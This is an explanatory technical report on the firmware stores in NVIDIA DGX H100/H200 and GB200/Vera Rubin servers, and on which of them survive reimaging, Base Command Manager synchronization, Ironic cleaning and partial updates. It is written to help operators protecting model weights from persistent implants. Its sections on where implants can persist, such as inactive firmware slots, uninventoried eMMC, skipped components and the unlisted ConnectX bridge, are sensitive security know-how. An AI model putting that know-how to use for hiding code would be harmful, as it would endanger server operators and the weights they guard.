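# Which firmware in a GPU server survives reimaging and reprovisioning

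## What firmware is and what "wiping" a server can mean

Firmware is software that a piece of hardware keeps in its own memory and runs in order to work. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it by its storage in non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. An AI server has dozens of these programs in the chips that run its fans, network cards, graphics processors (GPUs) and start-up sequence, and most of them are not stored on the drives.

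Wiping a server usually means clearing its drives and installing a fresh operating system, which leaves most of the firmware unchanged. An implant, which is malicious code hidden in a component to persist there, can therefore survive a wipe. Whether it does depends on which memory holds it and which procedure the operator ran.

An implant that survives from one user of a server to the next matters especially on machines that hold an AI model's weights, the learned numbers that encode what the model can do. RAND (2024) cited a reported $78 million to train GPT-4 and an estimate of under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments) to run a model, so a thief who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. A server has to load the weights to run the model, and the implant may still be there when it does.

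### Why a server contains many computers

NVIDIA's DGX H100/H200, a widely used AI server, has two main processors (CPUs), which run the operating system, eight GPUs, and many smaller controllers. Regenscheid (2017), in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, a draft written for NIST, wrote that a system has tens or even hundreds of microcontrollers with programmable firmware, including those in some fans and power supplies. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* lists about two dozen kinds of updatable parts. Separate controllers are practical because fans have to keep turning after the operating system crashes, and a drive has to manage its own worn memory cells whatever software the host runs.

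These controllers cannot all fetch their code from the drives, because the drives are among the last things the server can read. The start-up order explains why:

1. When power arrives, the first chips to start are the external roots of trust (ERoTs), each of which checks the signature of another component's firmware before that firmware runs.
2. The baseboard management controller (BMC) starts early too. It is a separate small computer that monitors the server, switches it on and off and updates its firmware, even when the server itself is off. Chamorro and Weekly, in *Cloudflare's approach to handling BMC vulnerabilities*, note that it often boots as soon as the system gets power, and that compromised BMC software could let malware persist.
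3. Complex programmable logic devices (CPLDs), small chips of configurable circuitry, turn on the supply voltages in order and release the other chips from reset.
4. The CPUs run the UEFI, the firmware that comes before the operating system. NVIDIA's manuals call it the SBIOS. It prepares the main memory and finds the devices on PCIe, the fast bus that links CPUs, GPUs, network cards and drives. Along that bus, PCIe switches route the traffic and retimers restore weakened signals, and both run firmware of their own.
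5. Only then can the UEFI read a boot loader from a drive and hand over to the operating system.

Add-in parts have their own firmware. Each GPU starts from its VBIOS, which it reads from its own flash chip. The GPU tray also has NVSwitch chips that connect the GPUs to one another, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA, similar to a CPLD but larger), and the HMC, a management controller separate from the host BMC. A trusted platform module (TPM), which stores cryptographic keys, has its own firmware. Every drive also has firmware, separate from the data it stores.

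A network card may carry an option ROM, which the UEFI loads and the server's CPUs run during boot. An implant in that ROM would run on those CPUs even though it is stored on the card. A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processors, storage and operating system. NVIDIA's *Upgrading BlueField Software Components Using PLDM* lists four kinds of firmware for one DPU, the BlueField-3: the UEFI and the firmware for the network controller, the card's own BMC and a security chip.

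### Where the code sits

A firmware store is any non-volatile memory that holds code or settings a chip uses when it starts. Settings count because they can change what a machine does without changing its code. Regenscheid's examples of critical data include the boot order and the configuration of Secure Boot, the UEFI feature that controls which outside code may run at start-up.

| Memory | What it is | Typical contents | When power goes off |
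|---|---|---|---|
| SPI flash | A small rewritable chip on a simple serial link, usually holding megabytes | UEFI, BMC and card firmware | Keeps everything |
| EEPROM | A smaller rewritable chip, usually holding kilobytes | Serial numbers, part data, memory-module timings | Keeps everything |
| eMMC | Flash and its controller in one package, holding gigabytes | A full operating system for an embedded computer | Keeps everything |
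| Memory inside a chip | Flash, read-only or write-once cells in the same package as the logic that uses them | A CPLD's configuration, a security chip's first code | Keeps everything |
| Volatile memory | Working memory (RAM) | Code that a chip receives afresh at each start | Loses everything |

Memory inside a chip is easy to overlook because it isn't a separate part on the board. The chip maker Microchip (2022) lists 2 or 4 megabytes of flash, an unalterable boot ROM and a small write-once area in a single security chip from its CEC173x family.

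A single H100 GPU combines several of these arrangements. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes how Hopper GPUs, the H100's generation, start up. A security processor inside the GPU boots from unalterable ROM. The driver, which is part of the host's software, then passes it the address of further firmware in the server's main memory. The security processor verifies and starts that firmware, which loads the program for the GPU System Processor (GSP). The GSP handles much of the GPU's initialization and management. According to NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*, the GSP files are in a directory under /lib/firmware on the server's drive, so reinstalling the operating system replaces them. A reinstall does not rewrite the settings stored in the InfoROM, the GPU's own non-volatile memory, and the GPU applies those settings again at its next start.

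CPU microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out its instructions, can be loaded in a similar way. According to *The Linux Microcode Loader* in the Linux kernel documentation, the kernel can read the microcode from a boot file and load it into the CPU cores early in start-up.

Reloading at each start removes an implant only if the source of the reload is clean, and the source is not always a drive. According to Regenscheid, FPGAs typically load their configuration at power-up from an attached flash chip. Cutting the power empties the FPGA, but the same contents reload when power returns. CPLDs keep their configuration until someone reprograms them. The question for any chip is therefore which non-volatile memory its code comes from.

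### Five procedures

People use "wipe", "reset" and "reimage" loosely for operations that reach very different parts of the machine. In order of increasing reach, they are:

- An *operating-system reinstall*, also called reimaging, replaces the operating system and its files on the server's drives. Regenscheid notes that an owner can replace the operating system and its loader completely and leave the hardware and firmware beneath them untouched.
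- A *drive erase* makes all user data on a drive unrecoverable, usually through a sanitize command that the drive's own controller carries out. It reaches leftover data that a reinstall can miss. Its target is user data, though, and the controller's firmware is something else.
- A *reprovisioning cycle* is the automated sequence that takes a server from one user or job to the next. Operators assemble their own. One cycle may consist of a drive erase and a reinstall while another adds firmware updates, so the name alone does not establish what the cycle rewrote.
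- A *routine firmware update* applies the vendor's current package with the vendor's ordinary tool and settings. It may skip a component that already reports the same or a newer version. It may also skip one for other reasons: in NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps* for the DGX H100/H200, the one-shot update of the motherboard tray includes the host BMC only if the operator sets a force option.
- A *forced full reflash* writes the vendor's image to every component for which the vendor supplies one, whatever version the component reports, and replaces the backup copies as well.

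The last of these relies on a feature that NVIDIA documents for another purpose. NVIDIA's *Forcing a Firmware Downgrade* describes how to return to an older version by turning on a ForceUpdate flag in the BMC, running the update and turning the flag off again. The flag works equally well when the version number is already right but the operator has no reason to trust the installed code. Even so, "full" covers only what is in the vendor's packages, and a store for which no image exists keeps its old contents.

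A component also has to restart before it runs new firmware, a step called activation. NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates* lists three levels of restart for the DGX H100/H200, and rebooting the operating system is not one of them. The BMC needs only its own reset. The UEFI, PCIe switches, retimers and GPU tray need a power cycle of the whole system. ERoTs and CPLDs need the mains power cut, either by unplugging the power supplies or by using a remotely controlled power strip.

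### Two routes to a firmware store

An administrator performs an in-band update by running a tool on the host operating system, and the tool sends the new firmware image to the component over the server's internal connections. NVIDIA's procedure updates the DGX's ConnectX-7 network adapters this way. A compromised operating system could interfere with the update or misreport its outcome, and the host's own protections can block it. Dell's *PowerEdge* support article describes an update that failed because the Linux kernel, with Secure Boot on, blocked the direct hardware access that an installer for the H100's ERoT firmware needed. Dell's remedy was to turn Secure Boot off.

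An out-of-band update goes through the BMC, over its management network connection, and does not rely on the host operating system to carry the image. On the DGX H100/H200, the operator can use NVIDIA's nvfwupd tool or send commands directly through Redfish, a standard web interface for managing servers. The operator then has to trust the BMC instead of the host's software. If the BMC itself holds an implant, every image for another component passes through a compromised computer, which is a good reason to start with the BMC, as NVIDIA's own sequence does.

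Update routes differ by machine and by part. For Grace Hopper and Grace Blackwell servers, NVIDIA lists the BMC, ERoTs, GPU and FPGA as updatable only out-of-band. In the DGX H100/H200, the Micron 7450 Pro drive accepts out-of-band updates only if it already runs a certain firmware version or later, and a drive with older firmware needs an in-band update first. The BlueField-3 package that a server's BMC can deliver includes the card's four kinds of firmware but not its Arm operating system, so updating the DPU this way does not reinstall that operating system.

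### Active and backup images

Many components keep a backup copy of their firmware as well as the active image they run, because a component with only one image may never start again if power fails halfway through a write. Some designs keep a further "golden" copy as a last resort. Microchip recommends reserving a section of the SPI flash for an incoming image, so that the system can authenticate the new image before copying it over the main one.

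The second copy of the firmware can preserve an implant through an update. NVIDIA's *eRoT Measurements*, written for switch trays of the newer GB200 generation, describes the usual process. The update overwrites the inactive slot, the component boots from that slot, and the previously active slot becomes inactive. The server then runs the new firmware and reports the new version, but the other slot still holds the complete old image, including any implant. A background copy removes the old image by overwriting it with the new one.

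That copy is not always automatic. On the DGX H100/H200, the operator has to request it separately for the BMC and the UEFI after confirming the new version numbers. An operator who stops at the version check has updated the active firmware but left the old code in the backup, and the machine could run that code again if it later falls back to the backup.

### Rewriting, checking and confirming

A procedure can rewrite firmware, check it, or confirm what it contains, and it can do any one of these without the others. Rewriting replaces the old contents of a particular store with new ones. Checking tests a signature before code runs. Confirming obtains evidence, afterwards, of what the store now holds. When asked whether a server is clean, people often answer that the firmware is signed or shows the right version, but neither fact establishes that anyone rewrote it.

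People most often confuse checking firmware with rewriting it when it comes to the ERoT. Microchip's *CEC173x Trust Shield and Secure Boot* describes how such a chip works, and the "cec1736" in the file name of Dell's H100 installer points to the same family. The chip powers on first, holds the processor it protects in reset and isolates that processor from its flash. It then reads the firmware image into its own memory and checks the digital signature, a value that only the holder of the private signing key can produce for that exact image. The chip releases the processor if the signature is valid and can otherwise test a backup image. This check only reads the flash, so a rejected image stays there until something overwrites it. Restoring a good copy is a separate function, which Regenscheid's guideline calls recovery and distinguishes from protection and detection. An old version with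 a known flaw also passes the check unless someone has revoked it.

Confirming which firmware a component holds is hard because the easiest evidence, the version number, comes from the component itself, and malicious firmware can report any version its author chose. Better evidence comes from a separate chip. The ERoTs in NVIDIA's GB200-generation switch trays report hashes, short fingerprints that change if any part of an image changes, for both the active and inactive slots. An operator can compare these hashes with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. Each reporting chip signs its measurements with a private key that no other part of the system can read, so a compromised BMC could withhold the report but not forge it. The reference values assume that both slots match, so an old image left in the inactive slot shows up as a mismatch even when the component has booted correctly from the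 new one.

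## Listing every writable firmware store in the server

An operator can't rewrite or check a firmware store without knowing it exists, so returning a server to a known state starts with listing every writable store. NVIDIA lists most of them for the DGX H100/H200, but across several documents.

### Components and their memories

The best starting point is the pair of version tables in NVIDIA's July 2026 release, 26.07.2, one for the motherboard tray and one for the GPU tray. NVIDIA's update steps now use a newer motherboard package, 261111, and refer to BMC release 26.11.10, both from November 2026. The GPU tray package and the separate package for the TPM and some drives are still from the July release, so the July tables remain a sound guide to which parts exist. The November motherboard package replaces the separate package as the source of out-of-band updates for the Samsung PM1743, Kioxia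 CM7 and Micron 7450 Pro drives. The steps also list a Kioxia CM6 drive that is missing from the July tables, so it is worth checking which drive models the machine contains.

The version tables have one line for each kind of part, so they don't show how many units a server has. NVIDIA's *Viewing the Installed Firmware and Package Versions* has a sample DGX H100 listing with one line per chip. NVIDIA's hardware overview gives the numbers of drives and cluster network adapters, which connect servers to each other.

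NVIDIA seldom says which memory holds a component's firmware, so the entries marked "inferred" below are based on how such components usually work. The ERoTs are the most useful clue. An ERoT controls access to the flash of the processor it protects, so a component with an ERoT almost certainly has a flash chip outside its own package.

| Location | Component | Role | Units | Memory that holds its code | Does NVIDIA ship an update? |
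|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motherboard tray | Host BMC | Manages and updates the server | 1 | SPI flash (inferred) | Yes |
| | UEFI (SBIOS) | Starts the CPUs | 1 | SPI flash (inferred) | Yes |
| | ERoTs | Check the BMC and UEFI firmware | 2 | Inside the chip (inferred) | Yes |
| | Motherboard CPLD | Power sequencing and resets | 1 | Inside the chip (inferred) | Yes |
| | Midplane CPLD | Similar functions on the board between the trays | 1 | Inside the chip (inferred) | Yes |
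| | PCIe switches | Route PCIe traffic | 2 | Unknown | Yes |
| | PCIe retimers | Restore PCIe signals | 2 | Unknown | Yes |
| | TPM | Stores cryptographic keys | 1 | Inside the chip (inferred) | Yes, in a separate package |
| | FRU data | Identifies replaceable parts | At least 1 | EEPROM (inferred) | Version listed, but no update step |
| GPU tray | VBIOS | Starts a GPU | 8 | A flash chip for each GPU | Yes |
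| | GPU InfoROM | Holds a GPU's settings | 8 | The GPU's own non-volatile memory, type unknown | Not in the GPU firmware image |
| | NVSwitch firmware | Runs the chips that connect the GPUs | 4 | Flash (inferred) | Yes |
| | NVSwitch InfoROM | Holds an NVSwitch's settings | 4 | Unknown | Not in the NVSwitch firmware image |
| | HMC | Manages the GPU tray | 1 | Flash (inferred) | Yes |
| | FPGA | Board logic | 1 | Attached flash (inferred) | Yes |
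| | PCIe switch | Routes PCIe traffic | 1 | Flash (inferred) | Yes |
| | PCIe retimers | Restore PCIe signals | 8 | Unknown | Yes |
| | ERoTs | Check the firmware of other chips on the tray | 15 | Inside the chip (inferred) | Yes |
| Network cards | ConnectX-7, cluster | Links the server to other servers | 8 | SPI flash (inferred) | Yes, as a separate download |
| | ConnectX-7, storage | Links the server to storage | At least 1 | SPI flash (inferred) | Yes, as a separate download |
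| | ConnectX-7, internal bridge | Internal connection | 1 | Unknown | By an unnamed "separate process" |
| | Intel 10G Ethernet | Ordinary networking | At least 1 | Unknown | Yes |
| | Intel E810-C | Ordinary networking | At least 1 | Unknown | Yes |
| Drives | M.2 drives | Hold the operating system | 2 | Inside the drive (inferred) | Yes |
| | U.2 drives | Cache data | 8 | Inside the drive (inferred) | Yes |
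| Power | Power supplies | Convert mains power | 6 | Inside each supply (inferred) | Yes |

### Counting the stores

The units add up to 90: 12 on the motherboard tray, 50 on the GPU tray, 12 on the network cards, 10 in the drives and 6 in the power supplies. This is a minimum, because the storage adapter, each of the two kinds of Intel adapter, and the FRU data count as one unit even if the machine holds more.

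The GPU tray accounts for more than half of the server's total because many of its parts are repeated for each of the eight GPUs. The July table lists the VBIOS on a single line, with one version number for the H100 and another for the H200, but that line covers eight flash chips, one for each GPU. An update that succeeds on seven of them leaves the eighth with its old contents. Each GPU also has its own ERoT and InfoROM, so the eight GPUs account for 24 of the tray's 50 stores.

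NVIDIA's sample listing includes 66 of the 90: all 50 on the GPU tray, 10 on the motherboard tray and the 6 power supplies. Of these 66, 17 are ERoTs, 17 are components whose firmware the ERoTs check, and 12 are InfoROMs. The remaining 20 have no ERoT of their own in the listing. They are 10 retimers, the 2 PCIe switches on the motherboard tray, the 2 CPLDs and the 6 power supplies. Some of these 20 may well verify their own updates, but NVIDIA lists no separate chip that does it for them.

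Ninety is the number of separately listed stores, and the number of physical memory chips could be lower or higher. It would be lower if a GPU's InfoROM shares a flash chip with its VBIOS, but the listing does not show whether it does. It could be higher because the BMC and the UEFI each have a backup image, and the listing shows only one version for each.

Power supplies are a clearer case of undercounting. NVIDIA gives separate version numbers for the Delta model's "Primary", "Secondary" and "Community" (probably a slip for "communication") firmware, which suggests that each supply has three microcontrollers. If so, the six supplies hold 18 stores and the total rises to 102.

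Each cluster ConnectX-7 network adapter also reports three versions, but the same reasoning does not apply to it. One version is for the card's own firmware and two are for option ROMs, one of which is for PXE, a standard for starting a computer over the network. The *DGX GB200 Firmware Update Guide* (NVIDIA, 2025) uses a single ConnectX-7 file whose name contains all three version numbers, so the three programs probably occupy different parts of one flash chip.

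### Parts missing from NVIDIA's tables

The largest omission from the July tables is the ConnectX-7 family, so an operator who works only from those tables would miss all of these cards. NVIDIA does supply firmware for them. Its *Updating the ConnectX-7 Firmware* lists different part numbers for the cluster and storage versions and instructs the operator to download an image for each.

The internal bridge is even easier to miss, because NVIDIA's update steps mention it only to explain an error message. When the operator runs mlxfwmanager, the tool that updates the adapters, it finds nine ConnectX-7 devices and fails to query one of them. NVIDIA says this is expected, because the device is a bridge that the server uses internally and that has its own update process. The steps do not identify that process, so an operator who follows them correctly will leave the bridge's firmware unchanged.

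Smaller parts are harder to assess. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 Service Manual* has replacement procedures for fan modules, memory modules, the assembly that carries the M.2 drives and a type of internal cable, but the firmware tables list none of them. A replaceable part may contain no firmware, so the manual shows only that these parts exist. In the table below, "documented" means that a vendor describes the store, "inferred" means that parts of this type normally have one, and "unknown" means that neither is true for this machine.

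| Part | Evidence | Status for the DGX H100/H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-module EEPROMs | Memory modules normally carry a small EEPROM with their timings and part data | Inferred |
| Chipset firmware | NVIDIA lists the chipset (PCH) among the motherboard tray's parts. On Intel servers its firmware normally shares the UEFI's flash chip | Inferred |
| Optical transceivers | NVIDIA's *Vera Rubin NVL72 Update Examples* list the transceivers of a newer switch tray as a component with updatable firmware | Inferred |
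| Fan controllers | Regenscheid notes that some fans contain programmable microcontrollers. NVIDIA lists no firmware for the DGX fan modules | Unknown |
| Voltage regulators | Many programmable regulators keep settings in their own memory. NVIDIA lists none | Unknown |
| Cable and riser boards | NVIDIA documents their replacement only | Unknown |
| Extra storage for the BMC and HMC | NVIDIA documents an eMMC for each of these controllers in the GB200 | Unknown |
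| DPU storage | NVIDIA documents a BMC and an Arm operating system on BlueField cards | Documented, but only for servers fitted with a DPU |

DPUs need care because NVIDIA's tables list them inconsistently. According to NVIDIA's *Core Components*, the DGX B200, a successor to the H100 and H200 systems, has two BlueField-3 DPUs, but NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* has no DPU line. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* has one, as well as lines for the ConnectX-8 adapters in the GPU tray and for several CPLDs that the older systems lack. A missing DPU line is therefore weak evidence that a server has no DPU, and an operator should check the card slots. The list should also include the "golden" Arm image, a further copy of the card's system software mentioned in NVIDIA's release notes for the BlueField's BMC software.

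Most of the unlisted parts look like less attractive places to hide malicious code than a BMC or a network card, both of which have a processor, megabytes of storage and a network connection. An EEPROM that holds a few kilobytes of memory timings has little room for a program and no processor to run one. Still, the UEFI reads those timings when it starts the memory, so a changed value could affect the machine. NVIDIA's packages contain no image for these parts, so the options are to find an image from the part's maker, replace the part or leave its contents unverified.

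### What rack-scale systems add

NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 spreads 72 GPUs across a rack. Each compute tray holds four GPUs and a BMC. Separate switch trays connect GPUs in different compute trays, and power shelves supply the rack. NVIDIA's *DGX GB200 User Guide* (2025) also covers top-of-rack Ethernet switches and leak detection.

NVIDIA's sample listings for these systems differ in what they include as well as in length:

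| Machine | Entries in the listing | Network adapters listed? | Drives listed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGX H100 | 66 | No | No |
| GB200 compute tray | 33 | Yes | No |
| GB200 switch tray | 16 | Not as separate entries | Yes |
| Vera Rubin compute tray | 41 | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin switch tray | 13 | Not as separate entries | Yes |

A GB200 rack needs 18 compute trays to reach 72 GPUs, and NVIDIA's example shows nine switch trays in each rack. With those counts, one rack has 594 entries from compute trays and 144 from switch trays, or 738 in total. This excludes the compute trays' drives, the power shelves and the Ethernet switches.

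Each switch tray is much like another server, with its own BMC, UEFI, FPGA, four CPLDs, several ERoTs, a solid-state drive and an operating system called NVOS. Reinstalling the operating system on every compute tray changes none of this. The drive also has room for two versions of NVOS. In NVIDIA's example, the operator installs version 25.02.1879, and the previous version, 25.02.1877, remains in the other partition. NVIDIA's bill of materials for the GB200 also lists ONIE, a small environment for installing a switch's operating system, under switch firmware.

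The power shelves also have firmware for their power supplies and for a management controller, the PMC. The PMC has a primary and a backup partition. An operator can see the version of each and must update each separately. By contrast, the DGX H100 listing does not show the version of the BMC's backup copy.

The GB200 guide also gives unusual detail about memory in its procedure for cleaning up after debugging. A debug token unlocks functions that are normally closed. After using one on a compute tray, the operator must remove it and reset the non-volatile storage of the BMC, the HMC and the CPUs. NVIDIA gives separate commands to reset each controller's writable file system, erase each controller's eMMC and erase the writable SPI flash on both processor modules. The firmware listing for the same tray has one line for the BMC and one for the HMC, but none for either eMMC. An inventory that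 looks complete can therefore omit gigabytes of writable storage attached to the two controllers that manage the tray.

Lenovo's *Update the compute tray firmware* describes a tray from the next generation, the GB300 NVL72. Updating the HMC also updates the processor and GPU firmware. The ConnectX-8 boards, the DPU, the E1.S drives and the M.2 drives each need a separate procedure, and Lenovo refers the reader to NVIDIA for the DPU's operating system. The operator has to write the firmware individually to all four ports on the two ConnectX-8 boards, so a list that counts boards would miss half the writes.

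Vera Rubin NVL72, the generation after that, has the most complete listing of the group. Its compute tray reports eight ConnectX adapters and five drives alongside the GPUs and controllers. However, the operator doesn't necessarily have a firmware image for every store listed. In NVIDIA's example, two packages contain firmware for 14 of the 41 entries, and the other 27 show "N/A" in the package column. On the switch tray, the solid-state drive, the transceivers and the switch chip accept only in-band updates.

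### Taking an inventory of a live machine

No single command lists all 90 stores on a DGX H100/H200. A reasonable inventory combines the BMC's records with what the host can find:

1. Turn the server on and let it finish booting. Dell notes that its own servers, by design, leave the H100 GPU baseboard out of the inventory when the power is off. NVIDIA (2025), in an earlier edition of the *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide*, lists an invalid firmware inventory during boot as a known issue.
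2. Run `nvfwupd show_version` with the BMC's address and login. Without further arguments the command prints the installed versions. With the names of firmware packages it also prints the version in each package.
3. Request `/redfish/v1/UpdateService/FirmwareInventory` from the BMC, which returns the same kind of information in a form that scripts can process. Every entry has its own address, such as `HostBMC_0` for the host BMC, and the operator later uses that address to choose what to update.
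4. On the host, run `mlxfwmanager` for the ConnectX adapters, `nvme list` for the drives, `lspci` for everything on PCIe and `dmidecode` for the hardware that the UEFI reports, including memory modules.
5. Compare the combined result with the parts list for the machine, and investigate any device that has no firmware entry.

NVIDIA's nvdebug tool automates much of this. Its documented collectors include ones for the Redfish inventory, FRU data, the status of background copies, PCIe devices, drives and a check of each GPU's flash. In the examples in NVIDIA's guide, a full collection takes almost 23 minutes, and a run with only three collectors, including the firmware inventory, takes about two seconds. A fleet operator could do the short run at every change of user and the full collection only on machines under suspicion.

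Even the combined inventory is incomplete. The host tools find devices that support automatic discovery, as PCIe devices do. EEPROMs and voltage regulators usually sit on simpler serial connections with no reliable way to discover what is attached, so software finds them only if its author already knew where to look. This partly explains why standard tools do not report the parts marked "unknown" above.

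The "Up-To-Date" column in `show_version` is also easy to misread. In NVIDIA's sample, the GPU tray's ERoTs run version 00.02.0120 while the package contains the older 00.02.0114, and the column shows "Yes". "Yes" therefore means that the reported version is the same as or higher than the package's, so a component that falsely reports a high number would also show "Yes". "No" can mean two things. For the host BMC in the sample, it means that the package has a different version to install. For the InfoROMs, it means only that NVIDIA's GPU and NVSwitch images cannot update them, so those 12 lines show "No" even on a machine with every available update.

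Sometimes the version is missing or incomplete. NVIDIA's release notes for the BlueField's BMC describe Redfish queries that intermittently returned empty strings for some components, and the notes for another release describe ERoT version strings with spaces in place of some characters, which restarting the BMC corrects. A blank field may come from one of these faults or from a component that has stopped responding properly. It makes sense to restart the BMC and repeat the query before deciding which, and to treat the component as unverified until it returns a full version.

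## What an operating-system reinstall and a reprovisioning cycle rewrite

An operating-system reinstall rewrites almost no firmware, and a reprovisioning cycle rewrites only the firmware that its operator has told it to. Of the three tools compared here, only the installer for DGX OS, NVIDIA's version of Linux, writes firmware code by default, and only on the ConnectX network cards. That installer reimages a single server. The other two tools are NVIDIA Base Command Manager, which copies a standard set of files to the servers in a cluster, and Ironic, part of the open-source cloud software OpenStack, which prepares whole physical servers for one user after another.

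| Store | DGX OS reimage | Base Command Manager image synchronization | Ironic automated cleaning, default settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system drives | New partitions and files | Files copied from the image | Erased |
| Data drives | New partitions, unless the operator keeps the RAID data | Depends on the disk layout and install mode | Erased |
| ConnectX firmware | Updated | Unchanged | Unchanged |
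| UEFI code | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| UEFI settings | Usually a new boot entry (inferred) | Unchanged | Reset on some HPE servers only |
| BMC code | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| BMC settings | Unchanged | Network address and login, if configured | Password reset on some HPE servers only |
| Firmware of GPUs, PCIe switches, CPLDs, drives and power supplies | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

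### Reimaging a DGX server

NVIDIA's *Reimaging the System* describes the procedure for DGX OS 7:

1. The operator downloads the installer as a disc image and compares its checksum with the one in NVIDIA's announcement.
2. The operator either copies the installer to a USB drive or has the BMC present it to the server as a virtual disc.
3. The server restarts from the installer, and the operator chooses an option from a menu.
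4. The installer prepares the drives and copies the software to them, which generally takes 15 to 60 minutes.
5. The installer adds the driver for InfiniBand, a fast network for clusters, and updates the firmware on the ConnectX cards.
6. The server restarts into the new operating system.

The standard menu option repartitions both the operating-system drives and the data drives. The installer combines the data drives into a RAID array, which the system treats as one volume, and makes it available at /raid. Although NVIDIA says this option overwrites all the data on both sets of drives, repartitioning and formatting normally replace a drive's index and leave many old blocks readable until new files overwrite them. An operator who needs the data gone should also erase the drives.

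Another option reinstalls the operating system without reformatting the RAID array of data drives. The installer creates a /raid directory but does not mount the array there. NVIDIA suggests moving files to /raid to preserve them through a reimage. Malicious files can survive the same way, although they do nothing until someone mounts the array and runs one. A record that a server was reimaged is therefore incomplete unless it names the menu option used.

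The ConnectX update is the only step in this procedure that writes firmware code. NVIDIA allows up to five minutes for each card and states that the installer updates no other system firmware. With at least nine adapters, the updates could take 45 minutes or more. The updates are weak evidence that the cards are clean. NVIDIA does not mention forcing the update, so the installer may skip a card that already reports the right version. The installer probably leaves the internal ConnectX-7 bridge unchanged.

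NVIDIA also states that reimaging does not change persistent hardware configurations, such as data-drive encryption and MIG settings, which divide one GPU into several smaller ones. Since these are only examples, an operator should assume that other settings outside the drives' files survive too, including BMC accounts and most UEFI options. The UEFI's boot list is a likely exception, because Linux installers usually add an entry for the new boot loader. This changes a setting in the UEFI's flash but none of its code.

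### Synchronizing an image with Base Command Manager

Base Command Manager runs on a head node, a server that controls the other servers in the cluster. NVIDIA describes a software image as a directory on the head node that contains a complete Linux file system. When a compute node starts, the provisioning system copies that image to it. An administrator can also use the `imageupdate` command to synchronize a running node with the image.

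According to NVIDIA's *Assigning Images to Nodes and Post Installation Configurations*, compute nodes load the Linux kernel over the network from the head node instead of from their own drives, so a malicious kernel on a node's drive would not run at the next normal start. But a malicious change to the image on the head node's drives would reach every server that uses the image.

Synchronization copies files, which means that the only stores it writes are the node's drives. How much it rewrites depends on a setting called the install mode. The available descriptions come from manuals for Bright Cluster Manager, the product that became Base Command Manager, so the details may have changed. In the version 8.1 manual from Bright Computing, the FULL mode repartitions the drives. Softpanorama's *Working with images*, which reproduces part of an older manual, describes two other modes:

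- AUTO, the usual default, compares the partitions with the expected layout and recreates them only if it finds errors. It then synchronizes the files.
- NOSYNC copies nothing if the partitions and file systems pass their checks. A node can therefore go through the start-up process and keep all its old files.

According to Bright Computing's manual, an administrator can also set the BMC's network address, user name and password as part of the node's configuration. This changes the BMC's settings but not its code.

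Firmware updates are a separate operation from image synchronization. NVIDIA's *DGX Firmware Packages* lists the DGX H100/H200 among the systems whose firmware Base Command Manager can update, and refers administrators to a separate chapter of the manual for the procedure. NVIDIA's *GB200/GB300 Rack Firmware Update* describes the integrated tool for newer systems. The administrator needs a license that includes NVIDIA Mission Control, a data-center management product, and has to place the firmware packages in a particular folder on the head node before running `firmware flash`.

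Even this command does not necessarily rewrite every component in the package. NVIDIA gives the output of a dry run, which previews an update without writing anything. Of the 14 distinct components listed, the tool would install new firmware on seven and skip the other seven, five ERoTs and two FPGAs, because their versions already match the package. An implant in any of the skipped components would remain.

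### Automated cleaning in OpenStack Ironic

Ironic lets a cloud operator rent out bare-metal servers, which are physical servers without virtualization. OpenStack's *Node cleaning*, the manual for release 2025.2, describes the automated cleaning that Ironic uses to prepare a server before its first workload and again between workloads. The in-band steps run from a small temporary operating system that Ironic starts in the server's memory, and the other steps run out-of-band.

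Ironic runs cleaning steps in order of priority, from the highest number to the lowest, and skips any step with a priority of 0. The manual lists the priorities for steps that depend on the server's make. *Configuring Node Cleaning and Maintenance*, from ESI, a project for leasing bare-metal servers through Ironic, lists those for the general steps.

| Step | What it changes | Default priority |
|---|---|---|
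| `erase_devices_metadata` | Partition tables and similar data on all drives | 99 |
| `reset_ilo_credential` | The password of iLO, HPE's BMC | 30, HPE drivers only |
| `reset_secure_boot_keys_to_default` | The Secure Boot keys | 20, HPE drivers only |
| `erase_devices` | All data on the drives | 10 |
| `reset_bios_to_default` | UEFI settings | 10, HPE drivers only |
| `erase_devices_express` | Drive data, by a faster mix of methods | 0 |
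| `factory_reset` | UEFI settings | 0 |
| `update_firmware`, `update_firmware_sum` and `update` | Firmware for which the operator supplies images | 0 |
| `one_button_secure_erase` | iLO, UEFI settings, logs and supported storage on some HPE servers | 0 |

On most servers, only the two drive-erasure steps run by default. Ironic first destroys the partition tables so that the server cannot restart into its old workload, then fully erases the drives. If Ironic cannot erase a drive, cleaning fails by default and the server does not become available to the next user.

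The manual lists eight firmware-update steps across drivers, all with a priority of 0. The three HPE resets in the table are the only steps that change settings outside the drives by default. They do not replace firmware code, and ESI notes that the password reset applies only if the operator has specified a new password in the server's record. These resets do not apply to a DGX H100/H200, which is not an HPE machine. The most likely choice for a DGX is Ironic's general Redfish driver, and every cleaning step listed for that driver has a priority of 0. Default cleaning of a DGX would therefore write only to the drives.

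Changes to settings can also pass from one user to the next. ESI's *Security Recommendations* warns that someone who leases a server can change its UEFI settings and those of iDRAC, Dell's BMC. An operator can turn on `factory_reset` to restore the UEFI defaults, but automated cleaning cannot apply a particular set of UEFI values. For iDRAC, ESI suggests saving the settings before the lease and restoring them afterward. Despite its name, the optional `known_good_state` step for Dell servers does not install firmware, but resets the iDRAC and clears its job queue.

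To enable a firmware update, the operator has to raise its priority and supply the images. HPE's `update_firmware` step accepts images for the BMC, the UEFI, CPLDs, a power controller and the chassis, but not for GPUs, network cards or drives. Since release 2025.2, operators have been able to write the whole cleaning sequence as a runbook, an ordered list of steps and their inputs. A runbook can include firmware updates, but it can also leave out drive erasure, and Ironic does not check for that. If the operator allows per-server settings, a server's owner can assign it a runbook that does nothing.

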